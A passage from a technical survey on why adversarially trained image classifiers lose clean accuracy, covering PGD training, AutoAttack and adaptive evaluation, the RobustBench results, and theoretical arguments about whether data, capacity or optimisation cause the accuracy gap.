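# Why adversarially trained networks lose accuracy, and whether it can be recovered without losing robustness

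## What adversarial training is and how much accuracy it costs

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network harder to fool. A network trained in the ordinary way to recognise photographs can label nearly all of its test photographs correctly, yet get every one wrong after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call a photograph altered like this an adversarial example. Adversarial training generates these examples throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The resulting network withstands far more attacks, but it usually does worse on unaltered photographs. Researchers disagree about why this happens and whether the lost accuracy can be recovered without making the network easy to fool again.

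*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the form of adversarial training that most later work builds on, and its experiments already show the loss of accuracy. One of them used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. A widened version of the common ResNet design classified 95.2% of the test photographs correctly after ordinary training, but 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network got 45.8% right when the strongest attack in the paper's tests had altered the photographs.

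A standard network is trained only on unmodified inputs, and a robust network is trained adversarially. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly, here 95.2% for the standard network and 87.3% for the robust one. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried on it, here 45.8% for the robust network. The accuracy gap is the clean accuracy of a standard network minus that of a robust network of the same design, trained on the same data, which here is 7.9 points.

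### The attack and the training objective

An attacker with no limits could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, so a definition of robustness has to limit how much the attacker can change the picture. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Each pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture has red, green and blue values that run from 0 to 255, and the usual budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in a picture at once. Mathematically, this budget bounds the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single value. Some work instead bounds the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change. Budgets have to be small because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, leaving a classifier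 no way to tell what it showed.

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the network's answer for input $x$ departs from the correct label $y$. Adversarial training puts the worst input within the budget in place of each original:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

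The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ that most increases the network's loss on a given picture. The outer minimisation is the training, which finds weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data $\mathcal{D}$.

The formula does not by itself force clean accuracy down. The attacker can leave the picture unchanged ($\delta = 0$), so the loss on the clean picture can never exceed the inner maximum. A network that drove the objective to zero would therefore be perfect on both clean and attacked pictures. No network gets close to this on CIFAR-10. Some errors have to remain, and the formula has no separate term that penalizes errors on clean pictures.

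Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a network of useful size. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the picture in small steps, each one raising the loss. With their CIFAR-10 settings, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and add to every pixel value a random amount between −8 and 8.
2. Run the network on the altered pictures and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign shows, for each value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
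3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Wherever a value has strayed more than 8 from the original, clip it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from the second operation until the picture has moved seven times.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered pictures and their original labels, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

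The moves and the clipping fit into one line:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha = 2$ is the step size and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ clips to the set of allowed pictures around $x$. Seven moves of 2 add up to 14, nearly the full width of the allowed range (16), so the random start does not restrict the search much. The procedure is expensive, though. Seven gradients for the attack and one for the weights make roughly eight times the computation of an ordinary training step.

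The theory behind the last operation has a gap. Danskin's theorem guarantees that a weight update computed at the exact worst case improves the whole min-max objective, but only for smooth functions. Common network components have kinks, and seven steps of PGD find only an approximate worst case. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both problems and rely instead on the observation that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of pictures. The runs ended at many different adversarial examples with nearly equal losses, which is decent evidence that other attacks that follow gradients would not find much worse ones. At this budget, training on examples from a faster attack that takes a single large step produced networks that coped with those examples but had no resistance to PGD.

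### Measuring robust accuracy

Measuring robust accuracy at test time requires solving the same inner maximisation as training, and it is just as hard. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Researchers instead run attacks and count the pictures the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a picture that survives these attacks may still fall to another one. Weak attacks can therefore make a network look more robust than it is.

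*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, to make robustness results comparable. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. The attacks run one after another, each on the images whose predictions the earlier ones failed to change.

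A defence can make attacks with fixed settings fail without being robust, usually by making the gradients uninformative. Adaptive attacks address this problem. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the agreed limits. Such attacks are hard to design well. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences, although most of the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, and concluded that designing these attacks cannot be automated.

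AutoAttack does at least warn users in some suspicious cases. A defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% prompted the warning. AutoAttack lowered that figure to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should not beat attacks that do by much. Croce and colleagues therefore made AutoAttack issue a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 points.

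### How large the gap is

RobustBench is also the name of the public leaderboard that grew out of that work. It lists AutoAttack results and, where someone has found a stronger attack, the lower number too. These are three of its CIFAR-10 entries at ε = 8/255, as they stood in April 2026:

| Network | Design | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | WideResNet-28-10 | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
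| Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leading entry | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In the design names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is a width multiplier. The leading entry comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) and was still first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the ranking in June 2026. We can't tell from the ranking alone whether progress on this benchmark has stalled or researchers have stopped submitting to it.

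The 1.1-point difference between the standard network's 94.78% and the leading network's 93.68% does not measure the accuracy lost to robustness. The leading network is wider and has more than three times as many layers. It also had 300 million synthetic images to learn from, while the standard network had CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs. A standard network with the same advantages would probably score above 94.78%, but how far above is unknown because, as Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench*, nobody has published the clean accuracy of a standard WideResNet-94-16. The entry from Mądry and colleagues is 7.64 points below the standard network, close to their own matched figure of 7.9, but their entry also differs from the standard network in depth.

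To supply the missing comparisons, Bunzel looked up the clean accuracy of a standard network of the same design for nearly all of the 186 robust networks on the leaderboard. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust networks were 7.59 points less accurate on average. The mean loss was 8.52 points on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs for which the usual budget is half as big, and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. On CIFAR-10 with the milder $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, it was 3.50 points.

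These averages are rough. Just over half of the baselines are proxies, which use the accuracy of a related design because the exact one had no published figure. WideResNet-70-16, for instance, is assigned the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8. Dropping the proxies changes the CIFAR-10 gap at 8/255 only slightly, to 7.92 points, but reduces the CIFAR-100 gap to 13.96 points on the ten remaining networks. The bigger problem is that Bunzel did not match the training data. Many of the robust CIFAR networks learned from extra photographs or millions of synthetic ones, while the baselines from the original design papers mostly did not. This mismatch probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

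### When accuracy counts as recovered

A method recovers accuracy if it raises clean accuracy while robust accuracy stays the same, measured at the same perturbation budget and under an adaptive attack. The baseline must be a robust network of the same size trained on the same data, because otherwise any larger network would count as a recovery. An adaptive attack is needed to rule out defences that just happen to make AutoAttack fail.

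The condition on robust accuracy matters because most training methods can trade one kind of accuracy for the other. Mixing more unmodified pictures into the training usually raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy. Plotting the two accuracies for every setting of the mix gives a trade-off curve, and changing the setting only moves the network along it. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that giving unmodified pictures twice the weight in the sampling formula raised a WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% and lowered its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. But the same change to a smaller network, a ResNet-18, raised both accuracies, by 0.69 and 1.40 points respectively, presumably because the original setting was a poor one for that network. If so, baselines need careful tuning, because improving on a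 badly tuned one can look just like regaining accuracy without losing robustness.

A better method gives more robustness at the same clean accuracy. Showing this requires comparing methods at the same loss of clean accuracy, which few papers do. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) makes this comparison outside classification, on the task of finding where a photograph was taken by matching it against a database. The score is the percentage of queries for which the top match is correct. On one model, the new method reached a robust score of 47.3 while losing 4.6 points of clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training reached at most 21.7, even when allowed to lose 10 points. A second model showed the same pattern (55.3 at a loss of 4.7 points, against 28.7). But plain adversarial training overtook the new method once the loss passed about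 13 or 14 points, and its best robust score was higher.

A claimed improvement can look convincing until someone designs an attack for it. In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) added a layer that treats the network's internal description of a picture, a vector $z$, as the starting point of a differential equation $dz/dt = f(z)$. The layer outputs the point that $z$ reaches after a fixed time. They trained $f$ so that pictures start near stable equilibria, points to which nearby trajectories return. A small disturbance from an attacker should then die away before it reaches the output.

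On RobustBench, adding this layer to a robust network raised clean accuracy from 92.23% to 93.73% but lowered robust accuracy from 66.56% to 64.20%. AutoAttack had initially put the robust accuracy of the complete network at 71.28%. The evaluators got the lower figure by attacking the underlying network without the layer and feeding the resulting images to the complete network.

Kang and colleagues had tried this transfer themselves, on a different underlying network, and still measured 57.76%. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) worked out why in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails to fool a network, and the underlying network was robust, so most of the transferred pictures were unchanged. AutoAttack also stops altering a picture once the network misclassifies it, which leaves examples that only just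 work and transfer badly. Croce and colleagues instead used a PGD variant to drive the loss as high as possible on every picture. The defended network then scored 52.2%, against 53.9% for the underlying network alone. They used 1,000 test pictures, so the difference is only 17 pictures, which is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the leaderboard's result. They examined nine defences that do extra computation at test time and found that none significantly improved on ordinary robust networks and four weakened the underlying network.

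MeanSparse, from 2024, is a more recent case. It adds an operation to a finished robust network that replaces feature values close to their average with that average, on the idea that this removes small disturbances. Applied to the leading network on RobustBench, it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 93.60%. But the operation is flat near the average, so an attack that relies on gradients gets no useful gradient there. When evaluators used a smooth approximation of the operation to compute gradients, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the 73.71% the network had without MeanSparse. On another network, MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the same adaptive attack reduced it to 68.94%. Bunzel, who uses only the AutoAttack column, still lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 network,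 at 75.28%.

### What could keep accuracy down

Saying that a robust network is locked into lower accuracy could mean several things. More than one of them may be true at once, and they call for different remedies.

The training objective may cause the drop in accuracy. Adversarial training minimizes the loss only on the worst-case input near each image, so the network may make avoidable errors on unmodified images. If so, a different loss function should recover accuracy with the same network and data.

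The accuracy loss may also come from the optimisation rather than the objective. In that case, weights that make this network both accurate and robust would exist, but training from a random start would not find them. One would then try other training schedules, or start from a network that is already accurate.

The network may also be too small. Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme case of this, in which some small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every picture, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. If size is the obstacle, the accuracy gap should shrink as networks grow, and cleverer training of a small network will not help much.

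The last possibility is that the data limit how accurate a robust classifier can be. In the mild case, an accurate and robust classifier exists, but the training set has too few examples to learn it, and more data would help. In the severe case, no classifier is both accurate and robust to changes of the size being defended against, so the only way to recover the accuracy is to defend against smaller changes.

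## Whether the data themselves force the loss

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial classification task and proves that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on it. Researchers still dispute whether photographs resemble that task.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

The label $y$ in this task is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input consists of one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

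$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

The strong feature $x_1$ matches the label $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%. Each weak feature is an independent random number with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. With $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time.

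Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise. The average has mean $\eta y$ and variance $1/d$, so its sign is correct with probability $\Phi(\eta\sqrt{d})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.03 for 10,000 weak features, that probability is about 99.9%. A classifier that uses only this average is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

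Suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to $2\eta$. Subtracting $2\eta y$ from each weak feature moves its mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, giving it the distribution it would have under the opposite label. The average then predicts the wrong label 99.9% of the time. In the example, $2\eta$ is only 0.06, which is small compared with the noise in the weak features and barely changes a strong feature of ±1.

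The theorem covers every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then robust accuracy at a budget of $2\eta$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof depends on inputs whose strong feature indicates one label while the weak features have the distribution of the other. On clean data this happens when the strong feature is wrong, so a classifier should follow the weak ones. Under the attack it happens when the strong feature is right. The classifier has no way to distinguish these cases. Let $q$ be the probability that it follows the strong feature on such inputs, and $s$ the probability that it contradicts both kinds of feature when they agree. Then

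$$\text{clean error} = (1-p)\,q + p\,s, \qquad \text{accuracy under this attack} = p\,q + (1-p)\,s$$

Because $p$ is at least one half, each term of the second sum is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the matching term of the first, which gives the bound.

For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The strong feature alone gives 95% clean and robust accuracy, since a perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change its sign. Raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points.

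Tsipras and colleagues also analysed what happens when a linear classifier (a support vector machine) is trained in this setting with slightly stronger weak features. Minimising the ordinary loss gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss puts zero weight on every weak feature and gives 95% on both. More data would not change this, because the theorem applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) contains a similar result for another family of artificial tasks, where adversarial training with unlimited data still lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount, except in one special case.

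This conflict requires $p < 1$, though. If the strong feature always matched the label, a network could rely on it alone and reach 100% standard and robust accuracy. For photographs, it therefore matters whether the patterns that a small perturbation cannot reverse are enough to identify the object. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that these patterns are nearly enough. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle patterns that people ignore.

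In their experiments on real images, the loss of accuracy depended on the dataset and the budget. On MNIST's handwritten digits, adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1) did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 99.36% against 99.31% for the standard network. At 0.3, accuracy fell to 97.37%. On CIFAR-10, a small ResNet dropped from 92.20% to 89.64% at 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. This steadily growing loss would fit the artificial task if larger budgets make more features unusable, but it could also arise because training gets harder as the budget grows. A linear classifier that separates fives from sevens gives more direct evidence. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold set by the budget.

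### Predictive patterns that robust networks cannot use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the equivalent of the weak features in photographs. They define a feature as any function $f$ that maps an input to a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels of ±1, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the attacker's worst change:

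$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful non-robust feature predicts the label on clean inputs, but an attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation within the budget.

One of their experiments removed non-robust features from the training set. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they took a different, random photograph and adjusted its pixels until it produced the same response as the original in the last internal layer of a robust network. They gave the new picture the original's label. Ordinary, non-adversarial training on these pictures produced a network with good clean accuracy and considerable robustness on the real test set. When they built the pictures with a standard network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. The difference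 must therefore come from what the robust network had filtered out.

The other experiment kept only the non-robust features:

1. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and choose a target class, for example cat.
2. Make a small perturbation that causes a standard network to classify the photograph as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Change the label to "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on the whole mislabelled set.
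5. Test it on the original, correctly labelled test photographs.

The same procedure on Restricted ImageNet, which merges some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, gave higher figures:

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

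Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. With random targets, a little of the accuracy may come from robust features that the perturbations shifted slightly towards the target. That can't explain the 43.7% in the last row, because if every dog carries the label "cat", a network that learned the visible shapes would classify real dogs as cats and score close to zero. The network must have learned from the perturbations.

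Photographs therefore contain predictive patterns that a robust network has to give up. It is less clear how much accuracy it loses by doing so. Non-robust features alone can achieve 63.3% accuracy, but robust features may identify most of the same photographs. Ilyas and colleagues describe data on which ordinary training picks up non-robust features even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Some adversarial examples don't involve useful features at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", which are flaws in one particular set of weights, and removing them should in principle not reduce accuracy.

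Defining a feature as any function is also very loose. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, instead used the principal components of CIFAR-10, which are easier to measure. These are directions in pixel space, ordered by how much the photographs vary along them. Discarding the first 512 of the 3,072 directions leaves about 2% of the variance, but a standard network trained on what remained got about 85% of the test photographs right. A network trained on only the last 1,024 directions, which hold 0.02% of the variance, got 39% right. Standard networks can therefore classify photographs using signals so faint that a small perturbation can overwhelm them.

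They then put the first 16 directions back in, still leaving out numbers 17 to 512. On this combined data, a standard network reached 86% accuracy and a robust one reached 35% robust accuracy. The first 16 directions hold about 72% of the variance, but a standard network given only those scored about 43% on the test set, though it could memorise the training set. Most of what a robust network can use to generalise on CIFAR-10 thus seems to lie in the middle directions. Prach and Lampert's robust networks rely on a design that limits how fast the output can change with the input, rather than on adversarial training, and the $\ell_2$ budget was 36/255, so the figures don't carry over directly to the accuracy gap at 8/255.

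### The distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the data do not force any loss. If two pictures with different labels are more than twice the budget apart, the attacker cannot turn them into the same picture. Yang and colleagues therefore measured, in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, how close each example in four datasets comes to a training example with a different label. Pixel values run from 0 to 1:

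| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training set | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Every distance is at least three times the budget, and just over twice the budget would be enough to keep differently labelled pictures apart. The SVHN figure leaves out three training examples, two of them copies of the same picture with conflicting labels and the third very noisy. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two noisy pictures. On CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures with different labels differ by 54 out of 255 in at least one value, so an attacker with a budget below 27/255 could not make them coincide.

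They then prove that separation is enough for a perfect classifier. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Compute for each class $i$ the function

$$f_i(x) = \tfrac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ is the set of all possible inputs of that class, and choose the class with the smallest value. A clean input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. A perturbation of size up to $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so the input ends up no more than $r$ from its own class and no less than $r$ from the rest. The right class still wins, barring a tie at the exact limit. The classifier is also locally smooth, because each $f_i$ changes by at most $1/r$ per unit of change in the input.

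This theorem does not apply to the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, because the task's Gaussian features are unbounded and inputs from the two classes can be arbitrarily close. Yang and colleagues also point out that the trade-off in that task requires a perturbation budget as large as the distance between the class means, whereas the usual budgets are far smaller than the distances in the table. They conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

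### What separation leaves open

That last comparison measures the budget against the distance between class averages in the artificial task, but against the distance between individual pictures in the table. A sample from the artificial task would pass the test that Yang and colleagues applied to photographs. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, even the closest pair of inputs with opposite labels among 50,000 examples almost certainly differs by more than 4 in at least one feature, because noise in so many features nearly always produces one large difference. Twice the budget is 0.12, so the sample looks separated by a factor of more than thirty, even though the theorem rules out a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust.

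Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers all possible inputs, while they measured only sampled ones. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none appear in the test sets. But close pairs are extremely rare in the artificial task too. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so we should expect wide $\ell_\infty$ distances between different photographs whether or not the classes conflict.

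A more refined way of looking for conflicts has the same difficulty. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, showed how to compute the smallest robust error any two-class classifier could have. Their method pairs examples from opposite classes that the attacker could make identical, since a classifier must get at least one of each pair wrong. Yang and colleagues cite this work for the finding that the minimum on standard datasets is zero at typical budgets. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the method to several classes and reports a large gap between existing robust classifiers and the optimum. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, extend it to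 cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, and test it on 200 MNIST digits. A minimum above zero would prove that some robust error is unavoidable on the examples tested, but finding a minimum of zero on a finite sample is weak evidence that a good classifier exists for new pictures.

Even if the classes are completely separated, a robust classifier may not be learnable. Prach and Lampert prove this with another artificial task. Each input has $d-1$ coordinates that are randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule $\phi$ assigns a label to every combination of them. The last coordinate is the label scaled down to a tiny number. Inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one of the large coordinates, so the theorem of Yang and colleagues applies and a perfectly robust classifier exists, namely $\phi$ itself. But a classifier can reach 100% clean accuracy simply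 by reading the sign of the last coordinate.

But an attacker can set the last coordinate to zero, and then only $\phi$ helps. Prach and Lampert choose $d$ so that the number of combinations is at least 64 times the number of training examples. The learner has seen fewer than 2% of the combinations and can only guess on the others, so robust accuracy averages below 51% whatever the training method. A classifier that learned to ignore the last coordinate would also be guessing on clean inputs, so its accuracy gap would be close to 50 points. That gap would come from having too few training examples, since nothing about the distribution forces one.

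Computation could also be an obstacle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes problems where a robust classifier exists and there is enough data to identify it, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find it. Such algorithms learn only from averages over the data, roughly as gradient descent does.

On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks came close to being both accurate and robust on the training photographs, but generalised much less well to new ones. One network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training photographs and about 93% of attacked ones, compared with 83.51% of clean test photographs and 43.51% of attacked ones. On SVHN, dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%.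 Yang and colleagues used a ten-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack, but if the gain is real, the data did not cause all of the loss.

The data can also limit accuracy in a more ordinary way, because some photographs are ambiguous even before they are perturbed. The Bayes error is the error that remains for the best possible classifier when classes overlap. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) uses it to derive an upper limit on the robust accuracy that anyone can formally guarantee. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) cites a relabelling of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators gave uncertain labels to over a third of the pictures. Most of these pictures must still be classifiable, since standard networks agree with the official label on about 95% of test photographs, so overlap between the classes can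 account for an error of at most about 5%. Perturbations can increase the overlap, for example by altering a picture so that its original label is no longer right.

### Recent theory for overlapping classes

Two papers from late 2026 work out how much accuracy classifiers give up for robustness when there is no gap between classes. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, compare a classifier's error under attack with the lowest possible error on clean inputs. They show that the difference is between half and all of the sum of the classifier's excess error on clean inputs and the share of inputs close enough to its decision boundary for the attacker to flip the answer.

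Their proof traces the conflict to narrow regions in which the more likely label switches. A classifier can ignore the switch and give one label throughout, which lowers clean accuracy, or it can follow the switch, which leaves every input within the budget of the new boundary open to attack. When the region is narrow enough relative to the budget, ignoring the switch causes less error under attack, so a robust classifier mislabels small regions that a standard one would get right.

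With unlimited data the cost of robustness remains in the worst case, and when ambiguous inputs are common enough it grows as

$$\varepsilon^{\,\beta(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

Here $\beta$ describes how smoothly the label probabilities vary in their least smooth direction, and a larger $\alpha$ means that ambiguous inputs are rarer. For $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$ the exponent is 3/4, so halving the budget reduces the added error by about 40%. Zhang and colleagues also derive a trade-off curve between the two kinds of error. For some budgets, methods that achieve the best possible rate on clean inputs cannot achieve the best rate under attack.

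Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, reach a more encouraging result for small budgets. They show that, among all classifiers, the best robust one and the best clean one have decision boundaries at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart, or a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the clean boundary is smooth. They contrast this with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which they describe as applying to linear classifiers, though its proof covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because Tsipras and colleagues fix a budget large enough to reverse the weak features, while Morris and colleagues describe what happens as the budget shrinks towards zero.

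A short distance between boundaries doesn't guarantee a small loss of accuracy, because many inputs may lie between them. The constant can also grow in proportion to the number of input values, $d$. The version for finite data needs at least about $(1/\varepsilon)^{Cd}$ examples, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3, which for CIFAR-10 is a number with thousands of digits.

Both papers assume that inputs of some class can occur everywhere in the space they study, so neither covers classes with empty space between them. Photographs probably violate this assumption, because nearly all possible arrays of pixel values look like noise. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews a condition that fits photographs better. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability inside a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the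 number of input values, and one does exist if the classes are also well separated. Photographs plausibly meet the volume condition, but distances between sampled pictures cannot establish that the classes are well separated.

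## How many parameters a robust and accurate network needs

Even if some function classifies photographs both accurately and robustly, a network may be too small to compute it. Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of size by training two versions of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The wider one has ten times as many filters in nearly every layer, and so about a hundred times as many weights.

| | Narrow network | Wide network |
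|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after ordinary training | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy gap | 13.3 points | 7.9 points |
| Robust accuracy after adversarial training | 43.7% | 45.8% |
| Loss on attacked training photographs | 1.11 | 0.0218 |

Widening the network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points under adversarial training and 2.5 points under ordinary training, so a good part of the narrow network's clean accuracy gap between the two methods came from its size. Robust accuracy rose by only 2.1 points.

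The last row shows that the extra weights reduced the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A loss of 1.11 corresponds to a typical probability of 33%, and 0.0218 to 98%. The wide network therefore fits the attacked training photographs almost perfectly, yet it gets only half of the test photographs right under the same seven-step attack. Its low test accuracy isn't caused by an inability to fit the training set.

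The small networks that gave the same answer for every picture were trained on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network (convolutional layers of two and four filters, then 64 hidden units) and kept doubling its size. The training objective can favour a constant answer. Assigning equal probability to all ten digits gives a loss of 2.3 on every picture, attacked or not, while a network that reads clean digits well but is confidently wrong under attack can have a much higher worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues attribute the constant answers to a lack of capacity, though their experiment can't rule out that robust weights existed and training failed to find them.

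### Why robustness can take a more complex function

Mądry and colleagues illustrate the need for capacity with points that a straight line can separate, though it can't separate the squares around them. In a small numerical example of the same idea, the horizontal axis separates two class A points at (0, 0.1) and (2, 0.1) from two class B points at (1, −0.1) and (3, −0.1). If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.4, the classifier has to be right on a whole square around each point. The class A squares reach down to −0.3 and the class B squares reach up to 0.3, so the axis no longer separates the classes.

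The squares don't overlap, because neighbouring points are 1 apart horizontally, so a robust classifier exists. Its boundary can't be a straight line, because any segment joining the bottom edges of the two A squares crosses the B square between them. The boundary has to pass under each A square and over each B square, changing height in the gaps. Each point added to the row adds another bend, while the standard classifier remains the same straight line.

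In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) proves that accuracy and robustness can trade off solely because the classifier is too simple. In the first of two artificial tasks, every feature equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 51% and its opposite with probability 49%. The sum of 40,000 such features averages 800 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who may change each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000.

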